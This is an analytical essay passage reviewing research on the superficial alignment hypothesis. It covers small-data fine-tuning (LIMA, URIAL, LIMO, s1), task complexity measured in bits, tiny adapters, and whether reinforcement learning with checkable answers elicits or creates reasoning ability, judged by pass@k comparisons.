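A small amount of fine-tuning can turn a base model into a chatbot whose answers people sometimes prefer to those of leading commercial ones. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis to explain this. It holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that "alignment", by which they meant training as an assistant, mostly teaches it a style and format. If so, they reasoned, a small set of examples should be enough.

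### A thousand good answers

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" (2023) fine-tuned a base model, LLaMA with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. The examples included 400 from the question-and-answer forums of Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit. The researchers wrote another 200 answers themselves and took the last 50 from a collection of language tasks. They wanted varied prompts but answers in one consistent style.

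Crowd workers then compared how LIMA and other chatbots answered 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA usually did better than a version of Alpaca of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. Adding 30 sample dialogues to LIMA's training data made it much better at long conversations.

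These figures include ties, so the workers still preferred GPT-4 in 57% of cases. They also measure which answer people liked, not which was correct.

The 1,000 examples did not come from typical writers either. From Stack Exchange, Zhou and colleagues took only top answers that users had voted up, then removed any that were too short, too long or in the first person. In a test with a smaller model, skipping this filtering lowered the model's average rating by half a point on a six-point scale. In the mixture formula, training on such answers gives more weight to the kind of people who write them. No one on the team had to be able to write all of these answers, because the forums' users had already picked them out.

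### Three examples in a prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went further and worked without changing the base model's parameters. They first measured how much post-training changes a model's choice of words. A post-trained model answered 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the token the post-trained model had chosen. In a pair of 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models, that token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" or the start of a refusal.

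This probably understates the effect of post-training, because at every position the base model continues text that the post-trained model began. On its own, the base model might have written something different after the first word. A few tokens can also matter a great deal, since 7.8% of a 250-token answer is nearly 20 tokens, and one of those could be the digit that makes a calculation right. The ChessFormers' results likewise depended on a few moves per game.

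The team then wrote URIAL, a 1,011-token prompt that describes a helpful and honest assistant and gives three sample exchanges in a polished style. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded them on safety. The table gives the average scores.

| | Base model, plain template | Base model, URIAL prompt | Post-trained version |
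|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

A prompt can change a base model's ratings far more than an expert role usually changes a chatbot's accuracy. But a base model with a plain template often doesn't behave like an assistant, so it has much more room to improve. For the largest model, about two fifths of the gain in ratings came from safety alone.

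The grades for factual accuracy are harder to interpret. The small Llama-2 model scored 3.56 with a few plainly written examples in its prompt and 4.16 with URIAL's polished ones. Three sample exchanges on other subjects can't teach a model many facts. Writing like a careful assistant may have helped it recall more of what it had already learned, or GPT-4's grades may have reflected polish rather than accuracy. One case in which post-training seems to have hidden a fact gives the first explanation some support. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral's post-trained version said no, while the base model with URIAL correctly mentioned Meta. In mathematics and coding, however, the open models with URIAL remained well behind OpenAI's, and the team thinks these subjects may still need training.

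### Copying ChatGPT's style

Ratings can improve a great deal without any gain in ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers, most of which users had posted online. Crowd workers judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of general knowledge and coding, the fine-tuned models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse.

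The fine-tuned models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model did the same 13% of the time and the fine-tuned model 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, a fine-tuned model compared two learning algorithms in a neat list with an introduction, but the comparison was completely wrong.

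The examples in this experiment came from a much stronger model, yet little of its ability carried over to the model being trained. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly helps a model use knowledge it gained in pre-training, which agrees with the superficial alignment hypothesis. But their results also weaken the main evidence for the hypothesis, because LIMA relied on the same kind of ratings.

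They had more success with narrow training, when they fine-tuned on 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT generated to resemble those in a test called Natural Questions.

| Score on Natural Questions | No fine-tuning | ChatGPT conversations | ChatGPT's short questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 20 | 15 | 27 |

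ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrow training closed nearly two thirds of the gap for the larger model. The training may have taught the model some facts, but it may also have taught it to reply in a few words, which helps on a test that requires an exact match. Chatty replies could explain part of the loss in the middle column.

A model fine-tuned on *LIMA*'s examples did poorly in a direct test of ability. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of the base model Llama-3 8B on those examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The first copy solved 14.7% of new GSM8K problems and the second solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two copies' answers using the instructions from the *LIMA* study, it preferred the first copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the second's 0.24% of the time. A supervisor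 who relied on these preferences would have chosen the model that was worse at mathematics.

### Accuracy beyond the first thousand examples

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether 1,000 examples are enough. They fine-tuned base models from three families on growing sets of examples, up to 10,000 for some tasks, in mathematics, coding, following instructions and questions that take several steps. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D as a power law:

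P ∝ D^(1/b)

Under this law, doubling the number of examples always multiplies accuracy by the same factor. If b were 5, doubling would raise accuracy from 40% to about 46%. The curve can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it had not levelled off at 1,000 examples.

GPT-4o also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept declining with more examples. Training beyond the first 100 examples therefore improved something other than style. Leaked test questions probably don't explain the improvement, since accuracy rose similarly on GSM1k, a private set of comparable problems.

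This is good evidence that a small set of examples doesn't bring out everything a model can do. It is weaker evidence about where the ability came from, because accuracy on a single attempt would also rise if the examples only made the base model's occasional successes more frequent.

The team also tested whether models can learn facts after pre-training. They collected 100 news events too recent for Llama-3's pre-training data and wrote two questions about each, one of which needed an extra step of reasoning. They compared the base model with a copy that had already been trained on multi-step questions about older facts.

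| Correct answers to two-step questions | Before seeing the news | After fine-tuning on it | With the event in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12% | 37% | 34% |
| Copy trained on multi-step questions | 27% | 55% | 71% |

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that training in reasoning helps a model absorb new knowledge. The table hardly supports this for fine-tuning, because the trained copy started ahead and gained 28 points, compared with the base model's 25. It much more strongly supports the narrower claim that the trained copy made better use of a fact in its prompt, which raised its score by 44 points, compared with 22 for the base model. The experiment also shows that post-training can add facts, since fine-tuning on the news raised the base model's score on the simpler questions from 8% to 65%. This is consistent with the hypothesis only because the hypothesis is that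 "almost" all knowledge comes from pre-training.

### Reasoning from small datasets

In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025), Nathan Lambert defends elicitation but rejects the word "superficial". Lambert thinks post-training mostly extracts and amplifies behaviour that the base model already has, and compares the base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team brings to the first race. The team often gains more from aerodynamics and other changes during the season than from the next year's chassis. Similarly, better post-training raised the average score of one open model, OLMoE Instruct, from 35 to 48 with most of its pre-training unchanged. After reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems, a base model may also reason at length and do better on many other tests, which Lambert considers more than a change of format.

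The Formula 1 analogy is less helpful for explaining where the ability comes from. A team that fits a better wing adds something to the car, so the analogy illustrates creating a capability about as well as eliciting one. Lambert accepts that post-training can teach new skills and says the hard part is knowing when a skill is entirely new.

Two projects from early 2025 applied *LIMA*'s approach to reasoning. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 817 mathematics problems with detailed solutions. It solved 57.1% of the problems on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, while earlier models fine-tuned on about 100 times as many examples solved 6.5%. The team argues that a few examples are enough if the model gained the relevant knowledge in pre-training and the examples show it how to reason at length. They note that Llama 3 was trained on 3.7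 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone, about twice as many as Llama 2 was trained on in total.

The comparison with earlier models doesn't isolate the number of examples, because the solutions also differed in kind. Ye and colleagues also selected the 817 problems from tens of millions, keeping only those that strong reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 failed to solve reliably. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) later compared their data with lower-quality data on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The lower-quality data gave better results, 50% against 40% on the 2025 AIME and 66.7% against 53.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions. A few hundred examples can evidently achieve a lot, but careful selection may matter less than Ye and colleagues suggest.

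For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning. They also made the finished model think longer by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop. This raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or about two more problems out of 30, without further training.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) cites the success of training on 1,000 examples as a sign that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights". This claim is stronger than the experiment supports, because Muennighoff and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained. The ability could have come from pretraining or from that earlier post-training.

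### Measuring adaptation in bits

Much of this dispute turns on what counts as superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the word with something measurable. They define a task T by its possible inputs, how likely each one is, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at a score δ, given a model with parameters θ, is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the score when it can use the model:

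C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P, θ) ≥ δ }

A program that solves school mathematics problems might need only a few lines if it can use a pre-trained model. Without one, it would presumably be very long, because it would have to contain everything needed to understand English and plan a calculation. In these terms, the hypothesis is that pre-trained models let short programs solve many complex tasks. The team set no limit for "short", since that depends on the score required, and plotted the best score they could reach at each program length.

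This puts three ways of adapting a model on one scale. In the table, an adapter is a small set of extra parameters attached to a model whose own parameters stay fixed.

| Method | What the program contains | What determines its length |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | Code that trains the model, and the examples in compressed form | Mostly the compressed examples |
| Adapter | Code that attaches the adapter, and its finished parameters | Mostly the parameters, usually at 16 bits each |
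| Prompt | Code that runs the model, and the prompt in compressed form | The code and the compressed prompt |

The team used the model itself to compress the text. A token to which the model gives probability p takes up about −log₂ p bits, so one with a probability of a half takes up one bit and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes up about ten. Text that the model predicts well therefore takes few bits to include. The team counted their own scripts but not the standard software libraries that the scripts use.

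On GSM8K, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits raised the largest, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, to 72.2%. Most of the shortest programs were prompts, and for those the script alone takes up 3,704 bits. If this program was one of them, the prompt added about 650 bits, the size of about 80 characters of uncompressed text. In translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

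Part of the gain on GSM8K may come from getting the model to attempt an answer. Without adaptation, it had almost no indication that it should write a worked solution. But the solutions also had to be correct, so the model must already have been able to do most of the arithmetic.

The curves also help explain why *LIMA* and Raghavendra and colleagues reached such different conclusions. The first kilobyte brings a large gain, and further gains require many more kilobytes. With 151 kilobytes, the large Olmo model reached 78.4%, only six points more than with half a kilobyte, and even the longest programs scored hardly any higher.

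### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models at different stages of training. On GSM8K, the best score they could get from the smaller Olmo 3 was 1.1% with random parameters and 67.6% after pre-training, the latter with a program of about 600 kilobytes. For the pre-trained version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the best program was 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly improved either model's score. The researchers conclude that pre-training makes strong performance possible and that post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it.

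The lengths are only upper bounds, because no method can guarantee finding the shortest program. For SmolLM3, the bound is probably very loose. Three billion parameters at 16 bits each take up about 6 gigabytes, so that program must have replaced all of the model's parameters. A program that large could contain an entirely different model, so its success would not show what the original one could do. But the GSM8K training data compresses to under 4 megabytes, and a much shorter program containing that data could in principle repeat the training.

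A second difficulty is that both models' post-training included GSM8K's training problems, which the researchers acknowledge may explain part of the effect. The program doesn't have to supply anything that post-training has already put into the parameters. For example, if developers taught a model an invented language in post-training, a short prompt would then be enough to make it translate into that language, even though it learned none of the vocabulary in pre-training. A short program for a post-trained model is therefore weak evidence that the model's ability comes from pre-training.

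SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K also rose after post-training, from 58.4% to 82.8%. No program the team tried, even one that replaced every parameter, brought the pre-trained version close to 82.8%. On IFEval, a test of following instructions such as writing only in lower case, the best score rose from 49.6% to 70.5%. If post-training only made existing ability easier to reach, and the search for programs was thorough, the best scores should have stayed about the same.

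But some of the 24-point gain may have come from extra training before post-training began. The pre-trained version came from the end of SmolLM3's first training stage, after which its developers trained the model on another 3.2 trillion tokens. Testing a version from just before post-training would help to separate the effects of the extra training and post-training.

### Changing thirteen numbers

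Adapters can be much smaller than the ones in these experiments. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, describe a method called TinyLoRA. It changes each of the network's large tables of parameters, W, to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W and capture the directions in which it has the strongest effect. The matrices P₁ to P_u are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, so each number changes the network in a way fixed in advance. Many or all of the tables can share these numbers.

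Training 13 such numbers (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. Fine-tuning the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it only to 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution contains a lot of irrelevant detail for the model to fit, whereas a reward only indicates whether an attempt was right. They think the model already had the knowledge and that training changed the style of its solutions, perhaps by making them longer.

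The 15-point gain depends on how the researchers measured the starting point. Elsewhere in the paper, the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, a figure taken from other researchers' tests, and training 13 parameters raises it by less than four points. The method helped more on harder problems, raising the score on a set of 500 competition problems from 64.6% to 74.6% and the average over six tests from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised that average to 55.2%, so training only 13 achieved about two thirds of the full gain.

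This model had also been through post-training, and its family, Qwen, may be unusual. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to ten models from four families, including base models. In the Qwen2.5 base model with 7 billion parameters, training a handful of numbers again produced most of the gain that much larger adapters did.

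They also replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler search, which tries one setting of the numbers, counts how many practice problems the model solves, and uses all the counts so far to choose the next setting. With up to four numbers, the search worked at least as well as reinforcement learning and used about 30% of the computation. Four numbers can't store much mathematics, so where they produce a large gain, nearly everything needed for the solutions must already be in the model. This is stronger evidence of elicitation than the small datasets provide, but it doesn't settle whether longer reinforcement learning adds abilities.

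### Short programs and skilled writers

A short program shows that an ability was easy to draw out, but not how good that ability is compared with people's. The mixture formula shows why. If a prompt makes a model almost certain that the writer is of kind z, the prompt must be at least about as improbable as that kind of writer, so encoding it takes at least roughly log₂(1/p(z)) bits. That minimum is a little over three bits for a kind that makes up a tenth of all writers, and about 20 bits for a kind that makes up one in a million. It depends on how rare the writers are, not how skilled, so a prompt that selects careless students need not be any longer than one that selects equally rare professors.

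The superficial alignment hypothesis is therefore compatible with both main views. Both sides can accept that the abilities come from pre-training and that a few examples are enough to change which kind of writer the model usually imitates. They disagree about how strong those abilities are, and finding that out requires comparing the model's scores with people's.

GSM8K is poorly suited to that comparison because its problems are for schoolchildren, but AIME is better. Few people could solve 57% of AIME problems, so the model that Ye and colleagues trained was much better at mathematics than the typical writer. A supporter of the average-persona view can reply that the model learned from the 817 solutions to imitate people who are good at competitions, whose work is also on the internet. None of these experiments compares a model with the best of those people.

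If a thousand examples are enough for much of the gain, a supervisor can have experts write them all or, like Zhou and colleagues, collect answers that other people have already approved. But a short program can still take a lot of work to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained their adapters for GSM8K on up to 395,000 problems with solutions, and the search by Kulkarni and colleagues needed an answer key to count the correct solutions. Without an answer key, a supervisor would have to judge the answers by how good they seem, and on the GSM8K problems that method led GPT-4o to prefer the much less accurate model.

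## Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

A program can check some answers by comparing them with stored ones or by running the model's code against tests. People still choose the problems and write the checks, but they don't have to demonstrate solutions or judge how good each attempt seems. A model trained by reinforcement learning on such checks could in principle become better than everyone whose text it learned from. Researchers disagree about whether that happens or whether the training only makes the model reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

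### How a checker trains a model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the usual procedure. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the checker gives an attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common algorithm, GRPO, then compares each attempt with the others in its group:

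A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive A and lowers the probability of those with a negative A. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one has an A of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model can earn it with faulty reasoning. But the checker can also accept solutions that no person has written down. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from the chip company NVIDIA, describes training on about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Some of the puzzles, such as Rubik's Cube, have many correct solutions, and any of them earns the reward.

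### How far training can raise a rare answer

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let p₀(y|x) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, q(y|x) the new probability, and R(x, y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

E_q[R(x, y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p₀)

Here the KL divergence is Σ_y q(y|x) · ln(q(y|x)/p₀(y|x)), and β sets the price of moving. Setting the derivative to zero, while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1, makes ln(q/p₀) equal to R/β plus a constant. That gives the rule from the first worked example:

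q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for all others. Correct answers then gain a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,026, before rescaling. If the starting model is right once in a thousand tries, its new chance of being right is

(0.001 × 22,026) / (0.001 × 22,026 + 0.999) ≈ 96%

If it is right once in a billion tries, the same calculation gives about 0.002%. So the same reward that makes one answer nearly certain leaves the other almost impossible to get.

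Many training runs use a much weaker penalty. NVIDIA set β to 0.0001, which would let the odds grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and Yue and colleagues trained without the penalty. NVIDIA also reset the penalty from time to time, replacing the starting model with a recent copy of the model in training. At a β of 0.1, one such reset would let the odds grow by a factor of 22,026 a second time, and the probability of the one-in-a-billion answer would reach 33%.

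Because the penalty is so weak, the main limit is sampling. A real run can only reward answers that the model produces, whereas the formula describes the best possible outcome, in which training finds every right answer, however rare. NVIDIA's team mostly sampled 16 attempts per problem. A solution with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt would appear in about 1.6% of such groups, and one with a one-in-a-billion chance would almost certainly never appear.

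### Many tries at one problem

To find out what a model could do before training, researchers let it try the same problem many times. Pass@k, the measure from the Codex experiments, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability s, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%, of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. In practice nobody knows the true success rate, so researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k of them would include a correct one. The formula is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n.

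The table compares extra tries with ideal training.

| Chance per try before training | 16 tries | 256 tries | 16,384 tries | One try after ideal training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | 99% | almost 100% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | almost 100% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 2.5% | 81% | 69% |
| One in a billion | almost 0% | almost 0% | 0.0016% | 0.002% |

For very rare answers, one try after ideal training at this β is about as likely to succeed as 22,000 tries with the starting model. The penalty therefore works much like a limit on how many tries the starting model gets.

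A model can have a high pass@k without being useful, since someone with 256 attempts and no checker still has to pick out the right one. Guessing can also inflate pass@k. Answers on AIME, the American school math competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

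Yue and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained versions did better with one try, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of tries grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 tries. The researchers found the same pattern in programming and in problems with pictures, although the starting models in those tests had already received some post-training.

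They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 2,000 competition problems, then tested it on those problems and 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
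| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Over the first 150 steps, the model became about two and a half times as accurate on a single try, while its score at 256 tries fell by less than one point. Over the next 300 steps, its single-try accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only three on the new ones, and its score at 256 tries on the new problems fell by more than four points. Much of the later training apparently taught the model the particular problems it trained on.

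Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. The researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the set of school problems, the base model gave at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest, and the trained model did for 23. On AIME, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found valid reasoning for five of the base model's six problems and four of the trained model's six. These samples are small, but they don't suggest that the base model guessed more.

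The sets of solved problems also overlapped heavily. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model failed on four that its starting model had solved and solved one that its starting model had not. Yue and colleagues conclude that the starting model limits what current reinforcement learning can achieve. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of tries.

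Coverage can fall because a network uses the same parameters for every problem. Training that strengthens an approach that usually works can make the model less likely to use an unusual one that a few problems need. The formula doesn't capture this effect, since it treats each problem separately and never lowers the chance of a right answer on any of them. Part of the loss comes from reduced variety, but when Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it still trailed the base model at large k.

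### Longer training

The best-known reply, *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), reported that training for much longer brought gains even on problems the starting model had failed. In the summary given by *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), *ProRL* argues that the starting model matches the trained one only in fields it already knows well, and that reinforcement learning can greatly extend a model's reasoning in others.

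The gains on a single try are large. In NVIDIA's report on a model from the same series, about 16,000 GPU-hours of training raised average scores by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The starting model had only 1.5 billion parameters, but it had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Its abilities therefore came from more than pre-training, and we can't tell from the comparison what a base model could do.

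Wu and colleagues, some of them from NVIDIA, compared two published ProRL models with this starting model, allowing up to 16,384 tries per problem. The later ProRL model solved 48 problems that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved at least once. Both solved another 2,388, and neither solved the remaining 793. Of the 48 newly solved problems, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the claim that reinforcement learning adds more in less familiar fields.

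Individual puzzles illustrate how much depends on the number of tries:

- On a hard graph-colouring task, the earlier ProRL model got 96% right with one try and the starting model 12%. With 2,048 tries, both reached 100%.
- On a different graph-colouring task and two other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of tries tested.
- On a task that involves counting legs, the ProRL model led by 28% to 4% with one try, but trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024.

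Some of the 48 gains may be due to chance. If a model solves a problem once in 8,192 tries on average, it will fail all 8,192 tries in a test 37% of the time, so the same model tested twice would seem to gain some problems and lose others. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain 175 losses against 48 gains. Testing with fewer tries also makes more solutions look new. Wu and colleagues counted 83 gains and 104 losses when they tested another model with only 256 tries per problem.

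A model can be trained on mathematics without these losses. Wu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on solutions, using the same base model and problems. On Minerva, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher with one try (40.8% against 36.0%), but the fine-tuned model scored higher with 256 tries (66.9% against 55.1%). Fine-tuning kept or increased the number of problems the model could solve on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four.

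The longer training extended what the model could practically do on some kinds of puzzle, but it made other problems harder for the model to solve. Most of the benefit came from getting the model to reliably solve problems it had previously solved only occasionally.

### Similar gains without training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes good answers more frequent, sampling differently from the base model might have much the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this without training, example answers or a checker. They raised the probability of each complete text to a power α, usually 4, and rescaled, which favours texts that were already likely under the model.

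This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. Opening A has one continuation, and the whole text has a probability of 40%. Opening B has three continuations, and each whole text has a probability of 20%. At a temperature of 1/4, the odds of A to B are 0.4⁴ to 0.6⁴, so the model chooses A only 16% of the time. Raising the probabilities of whole texts to the fourth power changes the odds to 0.4⁴ to 3 × 0.2⁴, so the model chooses A 84% of the time. Sharpening whole texts therefore makes the model less likely to choose an opening that is probable only because it has many continuations, each with a low probability.

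No one can compute the probabilities of all possible texts, so Karan and Du used an approximate procedure. The model writes a block of text, then rewrites everything after a random point. The software accepts or rejects the new version by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the whole old and new texts, with a correction for how likely the rewriting was to produce the new one. After ten such steps, the model writes the next block. The procedure generates almost nine times as many tokens as usual.

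For comparison, they trained the same models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The scores below are for a single final answer. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, HumanEval is the programming test from the Codex study, and GPQA Diamond contains hard science questions.

| | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Whole-text sharpening | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
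| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |

In the top row, lowering the temperature alone gives about two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning, presumably for the same reason it helped the chess models that imitate weak players. Sharpening whole texts gives 87% of the gain. A base model that draws its answers at random is therefore a poor baseline, because part of what looks like new ability after reinforcement learning comes only from choosing likely answers more often.

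The starting scores also vary with the set-up. The same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model scored 49.8% on MATH500 in this experiment and 34.5% in Yue and colleagues' experiment. This 15-point difference is larger than many of the gains researchers argue about.

Sharpening did better than reinforcement learning in programming, but the reinforcement learning had used only mathematics problems, so this comparison favours sharpening. The two base models come from the Qwen family, whose pre-training may have included similar problems. A third model, Phi-3.5-mini, had already been post-trained. It improved with sharpening, while reinforcement learning barely helped it in mathematics and made it worse at programming, so the reinforcement learning may not have worked well in that case.

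Karan and Du's result is strong evidence for elicitation where it applies. They gave the model no information about which answers were right, so the gain can only have come from the model's own probabilities. But sharpening, like lowering the temperature, also makes popular misconceptions more likely, whereas a checker would reject them.

### Chess models trained from the beginning

Nobody can say exactly what text most language models were pre-trained on. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* by putting chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters through all the usual training stages. They first trained the models to predict moves in human games from Lichess. They then fine-tuned them to write out several possible lines of play before choosing a move, using lines that a pre-trained model had proposed. Finally,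 they applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right.

Chess also let them measure the probability a model gave every legal move before and after reinforcement learning. For one model with 50 million parameters, they sorted the changes by type across puzzles of five difficulty levels. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of right moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a right move into the top three from a probability below 5%, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred.

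On one hard puzzle, the pre-trained model assigned about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves. Reinforcement learning then made the right move the most likely, though another wrong move still had a substantial probability.

Training did more than sharpen the moves' probabilities uniformly, which would have meant raising them all to the same power. The best-fitting exponent after 750 steps was 1.35, but applying it to the old probabilities removed only 17% of the difference between them and the new ones. This doesn't contradict Karan and Du, who sharpened whole texts, including the reasoning, whereas Shen and colleagues compared the moves after averaging over many lines of reasoning. Sharpening the reasoning could change the moves' probabilities unevenly.

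The right moves were also probably already within reach. A move with a probability of 4% has about a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 tries and a 99% chance in 128. An increase in moves that the researchers call "nearly absent" could therefore still be ordinary elicitation, though some of these moves may have started far below 5%. The researchers also measured the changes from the fine-tuned model, not the pre-trained one, so fine-tuning may already have made some of the moves easier to find.

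Reinforcement learning also strengthens wrong moves, which helps explain why it improves results little when a model gets many tries. In the larger models, it raised the share of puzzles solved in one try but left the share solved within 16 tries nearly unchanged. The smallest model in this comparison, with 20 million parameters, improved on both measures.

Models that predicted human games better before reinforcement learning reliably solved more puzzles afterwards. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a billion-parameter language model that they trained on mathematics. The results of reinforcement learning evidently depended on the earlier training, although reinforcement learning may still have added something.

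### When an answer counts as out of reach

Li and Liu count training as elicitation when it makes rare but reachable answers common, and as creation when it gets the model past a "barrier" of unlikely intermediate steps or supplies information the model lacks.

Most of the gains in these experiments come from answers that repeated sampling can reach, but which answers count as reachable depends on how many samples researchers draw. If a solution has a probability of one in 10,000, two groups could measure correctly and still reach different conclusions. Researchers who stopped at 256 tries would probably say that training had created the ability to find it, while those who went on to 16,384 would probably say that training had drawn the ability out.

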